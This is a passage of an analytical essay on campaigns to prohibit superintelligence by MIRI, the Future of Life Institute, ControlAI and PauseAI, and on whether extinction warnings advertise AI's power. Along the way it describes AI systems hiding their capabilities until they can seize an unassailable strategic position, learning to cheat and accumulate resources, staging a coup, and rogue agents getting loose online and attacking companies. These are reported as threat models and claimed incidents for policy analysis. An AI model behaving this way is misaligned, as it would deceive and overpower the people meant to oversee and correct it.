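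Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, announced the next change in a strategy update in early 2024. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), public communication and policy became the top priority. MIRI had grown more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt work on the most advanced AI systems for a very long time.

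Much of that hope came from how people reacted in 2023. In a *TIME* article that March, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and the article was the magazine's highest-traffic page for a week. MIRI found that non-specialists new to the subject often responded more sensibly than it had expected. Bourgon took part in a US Senate forum where Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking everyone for their probability of doomsday. Bourgon still thought policy efforts were "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan he knew of looked worse.

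One staff member dissented in a footnote to the update. They thought that research was MIRI's real advantage in the longer term, and that the debate needed technical arguments aimed at government scientists and company decision-makers more than philosophical ones aimed at the public. The dissenter had a point, because an engineer who expects his own team to keep control is unlikely to change his mind just because the public is alarmed.

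### The case for speaking bluntly

In May 2024, Gretta Duleba, then MIRI's communications manager, published its communications strategy. The objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. In the meantime, she asked governments and AI companies to prepare an "off-switch", meaning the international rules, controls on computing power and working procedures that would let them stop dangerous projects if they later decided to.

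Duleba expected political bargaining to weaken any strong proposal until it was ineffective. She thought politicians would pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they understood that building misaligned smarter-than-human systems "will kill everyone, including their children". This warning makes the loss of control personal, since politicians' children would be no safer if their own country won the race to build such systems.

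The strategy names three audiences. The main one is policymakers and their staff. The second is the people they ask for advice, particularly those who had learned to think carefully about risk in national security, because some policymakers can't assess MIRI's arguments themselves. The third is the general public, because elected politicians want to please their constituents. Duleba also meant to keep talking to technical experts, partly so that they could hold MIRI's arguments to a high standard.

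Several people had advised her to be more diplomatic and to save MIRI's credibility for when it mattered. She gave three reasons for turning this advice down:

1. Many other organizations were already taking the pragmatic approach. People who worked at them often agreed with MIRI in private and gave a watered-down version in public, which left a gap at the candid end.
2. Audiences are numb to ordinary politics and know when someone is manipulating them.
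3. The measures MIRI wanted were so drastic that only the full message would move anybody to take them.

Duleba thought the third reason was probably the most important. It fits the models of racing described earlier, in which mild worry doesn't stop a government from racing. The second reason is more doubtful. An audience can believe that a speaker is sincere but wrong, and Duleba accepted that some people might discount MIRI or stop inviting it. She also wrote that MIRI was new to this work and was very likely making some mistakes.

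MIRI planned "rock" content, such as a website or a book, that should stay useful for years, and "wave" content that responds to the news. Duleba imagined somebody hearing about the danger on a talk show, looking up the book, and then subscribing to a newsletter that would keep reminding them of the subject. She wanted to begin with the rock content, so MIRI explored a new website, a short book for general readers, and a detailed online reference for the complications the book would leave out.

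She also said her team would not organize protests, although some staff attended them as individuals. It would not try to make Yudkowsky more famous, because MIRI was already short of his time and energy and wanted other spokespeople. It would not build demonstrations of frightening AI capabilities.

### Candour and the prize

Duleba wrote that MIRI avoided demonstrations because they didn't play to its strengths, and because by the time anyone could demonstrate the most worrying capabilities it would be too late. She welcomed other people's efforts to demonstrate lesser ones. She didn't mention the risk of tempting builders, which suggests that it wasn't one of her motives. A working demonstration of what AI can do to a power grid might be the best advertisement a warning could carry, so anyone worried about that risk would have raised it here.

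The rest of the strategy doesn't appeal to the wish to avoid advertising a prize, and neither do Bourgon's update, MIRI's review of its communications in 2024 or its 2025 fundraising appeal. An employee, commenting under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, did explain that the institute had kept its research closed by default for fear of speeding up superintelligence. That fear was about giving useful results to people who already want to build it, whereas an attention hazard would make more people want to build it.

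MIRI opposes racing. Harlan (2024), in *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter*, reported that his colleague Rob Bensinger had disagreed with Aschenbrenner and argued that the US government should not race, and the 2025 fundraising appeal uses the phrase "suicide race". But MIRI says these things because it thinks they are true, and it says them without playing down AI's power.

MIRI states the power claim about as strongly as anyone. Its *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* defines superintelligence as AI that can "substantially surpass humanity in all strategically relevant activities", and gives military activity as an example. But in the print version, MIRI (2024) warns that a superintelligent adversary would make itself indispensable or undetectable until it could strike or "seize an unassailable strategic position". This is Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, held by the AI. An official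 who reads only the definition may miss that the advantage isn't his, which the second passage makes clear.

The clearest evidence against a hidden motive is Duleba's footnote to the objective of shutting everything down, where she wrote that never building smarter-than-human systems would be "tragic" and would squander a great deal of potential. MIRI wants humanity to build them, but only once people know how to do so safely. Bourgon made the same point in his update and predicted unprecedented prosperity if humanity gets through the transition. Candour requires people who believe this to say it, and an organization trying to keep quiet about a prize would hardly do so.

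The footnote gives MIRI's position the same problem as any conditional ban, though its condition is harder to meet than most. Bourgon wanted the halt to last until humanity's understanding had drastically changed and people could keep such systems out of malicious or incautious hands. The second requirement would rule out an obedient superintelligence that anyone could steal. Yudkowsky and Soares go further. They think people at today's level of ability shouldn't attempt alignment at all, but should find ways to enhance human intelligence and leave the problem to whoever is smarter as a result.

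Some people who share much of MIRI's fear think it says too much. Jeremie Harris co-founded Gladstone AI, which published the first assessment of catastrophic AI risk commissioned by the US government. In *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, an episode of Shapira's podcast, the host asked whether to get some bombs ready in case data centres went rogue. Harris replied that this was one disagreement he had with Yudkowsky: "Certain things don't have to be said." He was objecting to open talk of force, which a foreign government could take as a threat, not to MIRI's candour about extinction.

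*The Problem*, MIRI's main public explainer, relies on the view that AI will go very quickly from roughly human ability to superintelligence. A commenter thought some of its arguments for this were invalid, and would have been less critical if MIRI had concluded only that AI seems extremely dangerous and that our survival is uncertain. The commenter also asked whether three years of work on near-human AGI would change the conclusion, since that work would make a takeover much harder to predict. A government might race in the hope of gaining those same useful years. MIRI can't simply adopt the milder conclusion, because its staff don't believe it, and Duleba thought that nothing milder than MIRI's current message would bring about a shutdown.

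### A slow first year

The new policy was hard to carry out. MIRI began 2024 with two people in communications and hired three more by the end of April, according to Howe's *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*. Everyone agreed about the danger and the need for a halt, but Howe, one of the new writers, was surprised by how much they disagreed about the audience. Senior staff knew the many ways clever people go wrong when they follow a MIRI argument, while the new writers had taught difficult ideas to ordinary audiences, who may not follow a technical argument at all. Each group often doubted that the other's approach would work.

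By the spring Duleba had concluded that this disagreement was a major obstacle to finishing anything. A retreat in August settled part of it. To help resolve the rest, one writer tried services that test messages quickly, and Duleba held long conversations with people whose knowledge of AI varied. She had some success in confirming how people respond to MIRI's argument, but Howe wrote that much more testing remained.

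The website also missed its planned 2024 launch dates, partly because of trouble with developers and changes of strategy. The biggest difficulty was the writing, as the team made many false starts in trying to write approachably while keeping what Howe called MIRI's "precise, no-nonsense honesty". Some staff were disappointed by how little they had published, and demand for interviews fell. Towards the end of the year, Duleba stepped back from managing the team to work with Yudkowsky.

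Howe promised to err toward publishing on time in 2025, even when the team was not fully satisfied with the wording. That is a reasonable response to a year of delays, but it is in some tension with the idea that careful framing determines what an audience hears. A small group agreed about the facts and thought hard about every sentence, yet still could not agree on how people would take the wording.

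### The book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared on 16 September 2025. The title implies the control claim: "anyone" includes careful companies and friendly governments, and "everyone" includes the builder. The power claim appears only in the subtitle, *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*. People who remember only the title will therefore remember the part that deters, as advocates of making both claims together hope.

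The title also makes a broader claim than the book, whose central sentence limits the prediction to superintelligence built with anything remotely like current techniques and current understanding. A reader who hears only the title may dismiss it as too sweeping. An engineer who finds the limit in the book may decide that his own techniques are different enough for the prediction not to apply.

Soares explained the reasoning behind the title in an interview for Exame's *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), a Brazilian article whose headline means "If I am right, there will be no survivors". His argument goes roughly like this:

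1. Developers train AI systems on hundreds of millions of difficult problems, and the systems absorb whatever tendencies help to solve them, including cheating and accumulating resources.
2. The systems therefore learn tendencies and don't simply follow instructions, whatever their developers intended.
3. An AI much more capable than people would compete with them for the same resources, and people would lose, even if the AI had nothing against them.
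4. Today's systems are safe only because they would fail if they tried to destroy humanity. Once they could succeed, nobody would get a second chance to learn from the mistake.

He compares the companies' safety teams to alchemists who install extractor fans in the laboratory. The fans help, but they don't make the potion of immortality work. The comparison suits this purpose well because it admits that the alchemists want something wonderful but denies that they can get it. However, it relies on the listener knowing that alchemy failed, and a founder can reply that people once thought heavier-than-air flight was impossible too.

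Soares wants people to read the title as they would a warning that everyone will die if the bus goes over a cliff, not as a certainty. A tree on the cliff face might catch the bus, but it makes sense to stop first and argue about the odds afterwards. He also stresses the "if" in the title, since nobody has to build superintelligence. A careful listener will notice that Soares allows for some chance of survival, and someone who expects a rival to build superintelligence anyway may decide to gamble on that chance.

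The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. In its fundraising appeal that December, MIRI (2025) gave this ranking but not the number of copies sold, and wrote that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it earned. Journalists often either called it a must-read or dismissed it. A retired three-star general, several former directors at the White House National Security Council, Bengio, and the economist Ben Bernanke endorsed it on the cover. Public supporters ranged from the actor Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. That range is remarkable, but publishers choose which endorsements to print, so the endorsements on the cover aren't evidence of how a typical general or economist reacted.

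Two early accounts of the book do at least repeat its point about control. In a blog post also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the computer scientist Aaronson described an AI that kills everyone "in pursuit of whatever strange goal it ended up with". *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*, from the University of Texas project Ethics Unwrapped, said that we don't know how to align such systems and quoted the book's central sentence. Neither presented superintelligence as something to acquire. But both were summarizing the argument for readers interested in ideas, and the point about control is much easier to preserve for them than in a defence briefing.

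### MIRI's verdict on itself

In describing its history, MIRI concedes that its earlier efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency". It is more hopeful about its public campaign. "The mission is going well," MIRI (2025) told newsletter subscribers in December 2025, a few days after Bourgon testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons.

In the fundraising appeal, MIRI reported that millions of people had seen interviews with the authors and that mainstream coverage of the AI industry now routinely mentioned rogue superintelligence. It said that conversations with policymakers felt "meaningfully more productive" than a year before, and that several members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking. MIRI added that it was too early to judge the book's effect with confidence or to know how much of this would lead to action.

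These impressions come from people with a stake in the result, as they more or less admit. In the same appeal, MIRI says it needed to hire someone to measure which arguments and kinds of communication were working. Readers of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* pressed the point in the comments, where one thought it reasonable to ask why a rational donor should choose MIRI over other organizations and to hope for concrete answers. Donors gave just over $1.8 million and secured all $1.6 million of the matching funds, against a target of $6 million including the match. The total is some evidence of donors' enthusiasm but little evidence of whether the warning worked, because MIRI didn't know how many people who had once paid for research would also pay for publicity.

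By mid-2026 MIRI had widened its subject. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced AI StopWatch, a daily news and commentary service that also covers jobs, robots, privacy and low-quality AI content. MIRI hopes that readers who don't yet worry about extinction will come for these topics and then take its long-term warning more seriously. It describes the commentary as its writers' honest views, so this approach doesn't break the rule of candour, but it is softer than Duleba's plan to present the whole message at once. The newsletter also reported translations of the book into seven languages, an opinion article in *The Hill* calling on the United States to lead a global halt, and a survey of the audience at a talk Soares gave at Harvard.

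In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) review the year since the book's publication. They mention that Representative Brad Sherman held the book up in Congress in January, but they write mostly about AI itself. They write that Anthropic had "stumbled upon nation-state-level hacking ability" in its Mythos model, and that OpenAI's agents had got loose on the internet and attacked other companies. The first claim would interest any intelligence agency, while the second suggests that an agency that acquired such a system might not be able to control it. They again state both openly and leave readers to connect them.

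That autumn MIRI said that the global conversation on AI had begun. It linked this to a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, calls from chief executives and more than a thousand employees for a possible slowdown, and the series of incidents with rogue agents. If MIRI is right, it will be very hard to tell how much of the new concern came from the book, since people who had watched AI agents break into a company had less need of a parable about why developers might lose control.

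Soares's message has changed little. In an interview published on 21 October 2026, he put the probability that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 50%, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity*. The estimate is consistent with the book's more absolute title because it must also allow for the chance that nobody builds superintelligence in that time. He wants governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI and researchers to work on specialized systems for cancer research and safer driving, much like Tegmark's tool AI. He also told Exame that an agreement between the United States and China to track advanced chips like nuclear material would be enough to stop any company or other country from reaching superintelligence alone, which is his answer to listeners who believe the warning but expect a rival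 to ignore it.

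## Campaigns to prohibit superintelligence

Other organizations turned to the public. The Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023 and a prohibition in 2025. ControlAI, a non-profit campaign group, briefs legislators and drafts bills for them. PauseAI is best known for its marches. All three want to stop superintelligence, but they address different audiences and open with different claims.

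### From a pause to a prohibition

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute on 22 March 2023, has 31,810 signatures. It calls on all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies won't agree quickly. It also calls on the companies to use the pause to write shared safety rules with outside experts.

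After two sentences on how capable and momentous AI could be, the letter claims that companies were racing to build minds that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control". The proposed six-month pause seems very short for a problem like that, and a pause implies that the race will resume. Nine days later, in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute said it was not proposing to ban all AI research.

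The Future of Life Institute next called for licensing, in an October 2023 joint letter with Encode Justice, a youth group, titled *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (*FLI Open Letters*). The same year, the institute's director argued in *Close the Gates* for a stricter approach, choosing not to develop superhuman general-purpose AI at all (Aguirre, 2023).

The Statement on Superintelligence appeared on 22 October 2025 and was reported that day in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence, not lifted before" scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it controllable, and the public strongly supports it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reflected these conditions in the title of his commentary, *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence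 For Now*. The signatories don't specify who should impose the prohibition or how. Tegmark has said that experts and legislators can work out the legal definitions once there is the political will for a ban.

The Future of Life Institute says the statement is meant to create common knowledge that many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. In a race, however, the US and Chinese governments both need that knowledge, and the US government can learn very little about the Chinese government's views from a list of mostly Western celebrities and scientists.

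The broad list of signatories in Hardin's press release includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, Steve Bannon, the Pope's AI adviser, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. They don't all seem to have the same thing in mind. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that grooms children and serves advertisements, and said that this is what companies mean by "superintelligence". The computer scientist Stuart Russell called the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a demand for adequate safety measures. Someone could sign for either reason without believing that a superintelligence would be impossible to control.

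The number of signatures is uncertain. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counted more than 50,000. The statement's site now gives 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, but the institute's page for the 2023 letter gives 134,015. Even 71,390 is more than twice the number who signed the call for a pause.

In 2026 the institute began campaigning on much more than superintelligence. It launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI safety rules in February, and in March it joined ControlAI, PauseAI, teachers' and actors' unions and Christian groups in backing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The institute's summary of the declaration warns of companies replacing people and "concentrating power in unaccountable institutions". Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, a call to protest on 20 October 2026, similarly calls for "the people",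 not technology executives, to determine AI's future. In these messages "control" means control over companies, which probably attracts more allies, but a listener could conclude that superintelligence would be fine if the right people controlled it.

### ControlAI and the legislators

ControlAI's staff published *A Narrow Path* in 2024. It begins with the threat of extinction from an "unmanaged and uncontrolled path" towards AI, and proposes national measures to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. International institutions would then keep these measures from collapsing under rivalry between states. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* sets out how to campaign for this, by designing policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it, then informing every relevant person in the democratic process. It first describes the power of AI systems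 "more intelligent than all of humanity combined", and only then warns that humanity could lose control of its future.

ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, reports the organization's results in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026). With fewer than 15 staff, it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices by March 2026. Over 30,000 people had used its website to send more than 160,000 messages to American and British politicians, and it had worked on 14 videos with online creators. ControlAI now says it has briefed more than 300 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany.

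Campaigns to prohibit superintelligence have got furthest in Britain. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, 125 parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's campaign statement by 5 May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in the devolved legislatures. The same analysis finds that about 48.5% of politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting. About three employees did this work, starting with no parliamentary contacts. That is impressive, although politicians who agree to a meeting are probably more receptive than those who don't, and signing requires little of them.

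Politicians in Britain and Canada signed different statements. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Britain warns that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, but it asks the government only to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", so a politician could sign it and still vote against a ban. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Canada goes further and asks the government to negotiate an international regime to prohibit superintelligence. It describes systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", which combines a claim about the systems' power with a claim about loss of control.

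Supporters can easily mix the campaign's warning with a call for national investment in AI. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, interviewed Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords and one of the campaign's leading supporters. She wants the government to recognize superintelligence as a security threat and put guardrails in place, but she also complained that Britain is "being left behind" and wants serious investment in its own AI. The two requests are compatible if Britain invests only in AI that people can control. But a minister who hears both could easily fund a national AI programme and believe he was responding to the threat.

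In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, the bill would create new criminal offences, provide for monitoring of the steps that lead to superintelligence, and require the government to seek a global ban. Sobel told Parliament that "no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control". He described it as a rogue power inside Britain's own data centres, "under no one's command". This description is very close to the message that no one wins, because it presents superintelligent AI as enormously powerful but controlled by nobody.

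The bill's definition covers AI that can seriously damage national security because of its "capability to neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. A company therefore couldn't escape the ban by promising that its system would never use that capability, even if its engineers trusted their own methods. The bill is unlikely to pass, however, since private members' bills rarely become law.

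American legislators soon followed. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Senator Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* leads with loss of control, promising to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes the House sponsor, Representative Greg Casar, warning of superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI".

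The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of less capable advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had rules for them. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version generally applies the pause to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Both versions went to committee in September 2026, and neither has become law.

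### PauseAI and the protests

PauseAI (2024) asks governments to halt the training of any system that surpasses GPT-4 until people know how to build such systems safely and can keep them "under democratic control". It addresses the United States in particular, because nearly all the leading companies are there. These conditions resemble the institute's, but they would apply to far less capable systems. Companies surpassed GPT-4 long ago, so the proposal would stop them from training successors to products that people use every day.

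PauseAI's *Theory of Change* explains that pausing is difficult because companies can make a lot of money by being first to develop a new AI, and countries "can gain a lot of power". PauseAI therefore doesn't expect any company or country to pause alone, and wants an international treaty. This is a sensible explanation of the problem, but PauseAI is also telling governments that they would benefit from being first. It could reply that this is true only of the next model, not of superintelligence, but readers would have to work that out themselves.

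The group addresses both politicians and the public. PauseAI took Russell and its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, to speak to members of the European Parliament, and demonstrated outside the Parliament's building on 23 February 2026. Its British branch led hundreds of people through London in November. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* quotes three of them. Chris, 33, said that superintelligence could be "beyond our wildest dreams in terms of power", then added that it might extinguish human life. Josh, 24, also warned of extinction. Alastair, 60, said that "nobody will win this race".

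At another protest that month, about 150 people outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters demanded a treaty between the United States and China. According to enikos.gr's *«Stop The AI Race»*, one placard read that in a race to the cliff, no one wins, and another called AI a weapon of mass destruction. An organization that words its website carefully still can't control the wording of every placard.

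| Text | Who should act | What it asks for | Claim that comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, pause letter, 2023 | AI companies, or governments if they refuse | A pause of at least six months | Power, with control two sentences later |
| Future of Life Institute, Statement, 2025 | Nobody named | A prohibition with two conditions | Benefits of AI tools, then power |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2024 | Policymakers | No superintelligence for 20 years | Control |
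| ControlAI, British statement | British government | Binding regulation | Extinction |
| ControlAI, Canadian statement | Canadian government | An international prohibition | Power and control together |
| PauseAI, proposal, 2024 | Governments, especially the US | A pause until AI is safe and under democratic control | Control, as a condition |
| Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, announcement, 2026 | US Congress | A permanent ban, and a pause on other advanced AI | Control |

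### Bans and licences

Under a licensing scheme, a regulator approves systems that meet its safety rules. This assumes that some applicant could meet them. If nobody can control a superintelligence, the regulator would have to refuse every application to build one, and a ban would do that more simply. A ban also gives companies less reason to hurry than licensing does, because the first company to get a licence might have the market to itself.

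Laws that rely on switching AI off fit the control claim even less well. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down dangerous models and would require companies to build the technical means to do so. This may be useful for today's agents, but a politician who votes for it could conclude that it will always be possible to shut AI down.

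A ban and a licence differ less than campaigners sometimes suggest. Tegmark's comparison with unapproved drugs shows this, since regulators in effect ban every medicine until it passes clinical trials. The Statement's prohibition works in much the same way but is harder to lift, because a company would have to persuade most scientists and the public rather than one regulator.

A ban also has to cover AI that people may be able to control. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, which is close to the usual definition of AGI. Someone who thinks nobody could control a vastly superhuman system may still expect to control one that only matches people, at least for some useful months, so warnings about loss of control won't be enough to persuade them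 to ban it.

In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour distinguish, on ControlAI's behalf, between superintelligence and its precursors, which include data centres and today's AI systems. They think a country should ban superintelligence even if no other country does, because an uncontrollable system could stage a coup against the government that allowed it. If superintelligence can't be controlled, a country loses nothing by giving it up. But Leahy and Alfour oppose a unilateral ban on new data centres, because the precursors help countries win wars and do science.

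This distinction is more consistent than treating all AI alike, and it may well appeal to a national security official. But it also implies that every step towards superintelligence except the last makes the official's country stronger. Nobody knows exactly where the last step is, and by the same argument, stopping too early would be "unilateral disarmament".

### How a ban can make something look desirable

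A ban on superintelligence implies that somebody could build it, and soon enough to need a law. Many people will also assume that the builder would gain something, because otherwise there would be no need to forbid it.

Calling for a ban on superintelligence doesn't have to imply that it is a prize. Governments ban drunk driving because some drivers overestimate their abilities and endanger everyone else. Campaigners need people to think of superintelligence in the same way, and the right precedents help. TIME's *The AI Ban We Need* (2025) opens with the claim about loss of control and recalls how countries came together to save the ozone layer. PauseAI mentions the treaties on ozone-destroying CFCs and blinding laser weapons, while the 2023 pause letter cited human cloning. No country expected CFCs to bring it strategic dominance. Manufacturers also had substitutes for CFCs to sell, and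 tool AI could similarly serve as a substitute for superintelligence.

Nuclear comparisons are riskier because several governments built nuclear weapons to gain power, and most still have them. Stephen Fry says in his endorsement on ControlAI's website that superintelligence could threaten our species as much as nuclear power or more. Sanders and Casar's summary compares the bill's prison sentences of up to 20 years with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. These comparisons do make the danger easy to grasp and suggest a model for inspections.

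Supporters of a ban can also advertise the prize when they acknowledge that superintelligence could go well. The Associated Press' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* quotes an OpenAI safety researcher who backs the bill because superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Most people would take this as a reason for caution, but a founder who expects to succeed could be encouraged to try building it.

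### Enforcement and China

The most practical objection to a ban is that nobody could enforce it. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft international agreement gives the most detailed answer. Governments would monitor any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so the limit equals roughly 48 to 160 home computers. An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would approve inspections and make its decisions unanimously. The unanimity rule would reassure both governments, but it could also let either one block an inspection of its own sites.

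In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) draws on MIRI's research to propose a treaty to prohibit superintelligence. He cites arms control agreements as precedents but accepts that verifying compliance would be difficult, particularly when inspectors have to tell harmless AI from dangerous AI.

Better algorithms would make a prohibition even harder to enforce. Leahy and Alfour report that OpenAI's GPT-2 may have cost about $43,000 to train originally, and that an equivalent model now costs about $73. They use these figures to show that banning new data centres would not be enough. Such a fall in cost is also a problem for any fixed limit on chips. If the computing power needed for a dangerous system fell by the same factor of about 590, a project that now required 10,000 chips would eventually need only 17. This exaggerates the problem, because some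 of the saving presumably came from cheaper chips rather than better algorithms. But a treaty would probably still have to keep lowering its limit or restrict research as well. Scher proposes restricting both large-scale training and research.

Critics also say that a ban would hand the lead to China. The Associated Press calls this one of the central arguments against sweeping restrictions. Zack M. Davis, a former software engineer at the San Francisco protest, accepted the premise. If Anthropic alone slows down, he said, OpenAI takes the lead, and if the United States alone slows down, China does. He concluded that only a treaty could work. Sanders gave a similar answer, noting that Ronald Reagan, an arch-conservative, had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev.

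ControlAI's reply is more specific. Leahy and Alfour want agreements that take effect only when enough countries have joined, so nobody has to take a "leap of faith". Each side would verify what the other was doing. Violators could face export controls, sanctions or trade embargoes, and the other countries would have "a legitimate right to self-defense" against any state that pursued superintelligence.

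This deals well with the fear of being the only country to stop, but less well with a Chinese refusal to join, because the agreement might then never take effect. The United States could still ban superintelligence at home, but that wouldn't protect Americans from a Chinese one. The remaining options are pressure and perhaps force, which could start the war the treaty was supposed to make unnecessary.

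Miotti's longer-term plan is to persuade a critical mass of countries to take superintelligence at least as seriously as nuclear war. In the models of racing described earlier, that level of concern makes imperfect verification good enough. But those models require both sides to be afraid, and ControlAI's published work is in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany. It plans to expand to the rest of the G7, which does not include China. Its campaign might still reach Beijing indirectly if Chinese officials notice that Western legislators are worried and believe they are sincere.

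### The people who did not turn

Many people who worry about AI have not joined these campaigns. In 2025 Tegmark divided those who identify with AI safety into two camps. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely", usually because its members think somebody will build it anyway. Camp B doesn't want to race, because its members expect superintelligence to be uncontrollable, disempower people or kill them.

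Tegmark thinks the two camps were hard to tell apart in 2023, when members of both signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, were among the signers. The Statement on Superintelligence separated the camps. Tegmark personally invited the chief executives of all the leading American AI companies to sign it, and none did. But he doesn't think a person's employer fully explains which camp they are in. Someone at one of the top companies told him they would sign if they weren't afraid for their career.

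Tegmark says that top decision-makers are mostly unaware of the division and ask him whether he is for or against AI. This matters for the loss-of-control message because an official who has heard both Altman and Tegmark warn of extinction may conclude that everyone agrees about the danger, and that the sensible response is to make sure the most responsible company builds superintelligence first.

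Camp B doesn't reject every kind of race, however. Tegmark expects binding safety standards to leave room for powerful tools, which he says people could even use to seek economic and military dominance if they wanted to. His warning therefore still includes a prize, though a smaller one than superintelligence.

One reader agreed with the division and applied it to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. He thought most of its money and influence supported Camp A, and wrote that this was why he no longer really considered himself a member. Another reader replied with an informal poll of the movement's online forum. Of the 39 voters, 13% never wanted anyone to build AGI, 26% wanted some form of pause now, and 21% wanted a pause if a particular event or threshold occurred. Another 31% preferred other regulation, and 5% wanted a safe American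 laboratory to speed up. The first reader objected that the voters included no large donors and nobody from the major organizations. Both may be right, since people who answer forum polls rarely decide where the money goes.

The poll also suggests that there are more than two camps. Someone who wants to wait for a warning sign before pausing isn't racing, but might not sign a call for prohibition today. The Center for AI Safety has agreed to deliver a milder demand to legislators. In Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a group of online creators with more than 300 million subscribers warns that "AI is moving faster than our ability to control it". They ask for a global slowdown through international agreements and don't mention a ban. Further down the page, they call AI potentially "the best thing that ever happens to humanity".

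Kokotajlo and his co-authors don't fit either camp. Axios reported that their plan would have governments slow research, force AI companies to be more open, and spread power across more companies and countries. Rodriguez and Cox write that this verified slowdown is meant to lead to superintelligence in 2040, after a cautious decade of alignment work. Even during the slowdown, the economy would roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. Kokotajlo argues that delay would give society more time to prepare. An investor could come away thinking about the annual doubling and who will own the superintelligence in 2040.

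## The dispute over whether audiences hear only "power"

If officials and investors always come away with the attractive half of a warning, it hardly matters how carefully a campaign words the rest. Two critics come close to saying this. In *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*, Samin worries about what governments hear. Landau-Taylor, writing in Palladium magazine in January 2025, predicts what they will do about it. The two disagree about the remedy, since Samin wants advocates to explain the danger more fully, while Landau-Taylor thinks that convincing the US government would itself be a mistake. But their claims can be combined into a case that no framing will work:

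1. A warning strong enough to justify a ban has to tell people that superintelligence is achievable and would be immensely powerful.
2. Officials and investors take in that part much more readily than the part about losing control.
3. Those who do hear about losing control discount it, because they distrust the speaker or expect their own side to solve the problem.
4. Defence ministries and intelligence agencies exist to gain advantages over rivals, so they fund whatever they think is powerful.
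5. Without the warning, many of these people would not have thought superintelligence worth pursuing.

If all these premises are true, a warning leads more people to build AI than it deters. Few people dispute the first premise, so the disagreement is about the others.

### Selective hearing

Samin's claim that intelligence agencies will hear points about capability "ten times louder" than points about danger is a guess. He says his essay is based on "handwavy models" and some relevant experience, and he gives no example of an agency reacting this way. If the figure were literally accurate, framing could make little difference. An advocate with an hour to brief an agency would have to spend about 55 minutes on loss of control for the agency to hear both points equally.

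Samin's answer is to explain the full argument for extinction risk. Partial warnings about hackers, bioweapons or jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its rules) emphasize AI's power much more than the risk of losing control of it.

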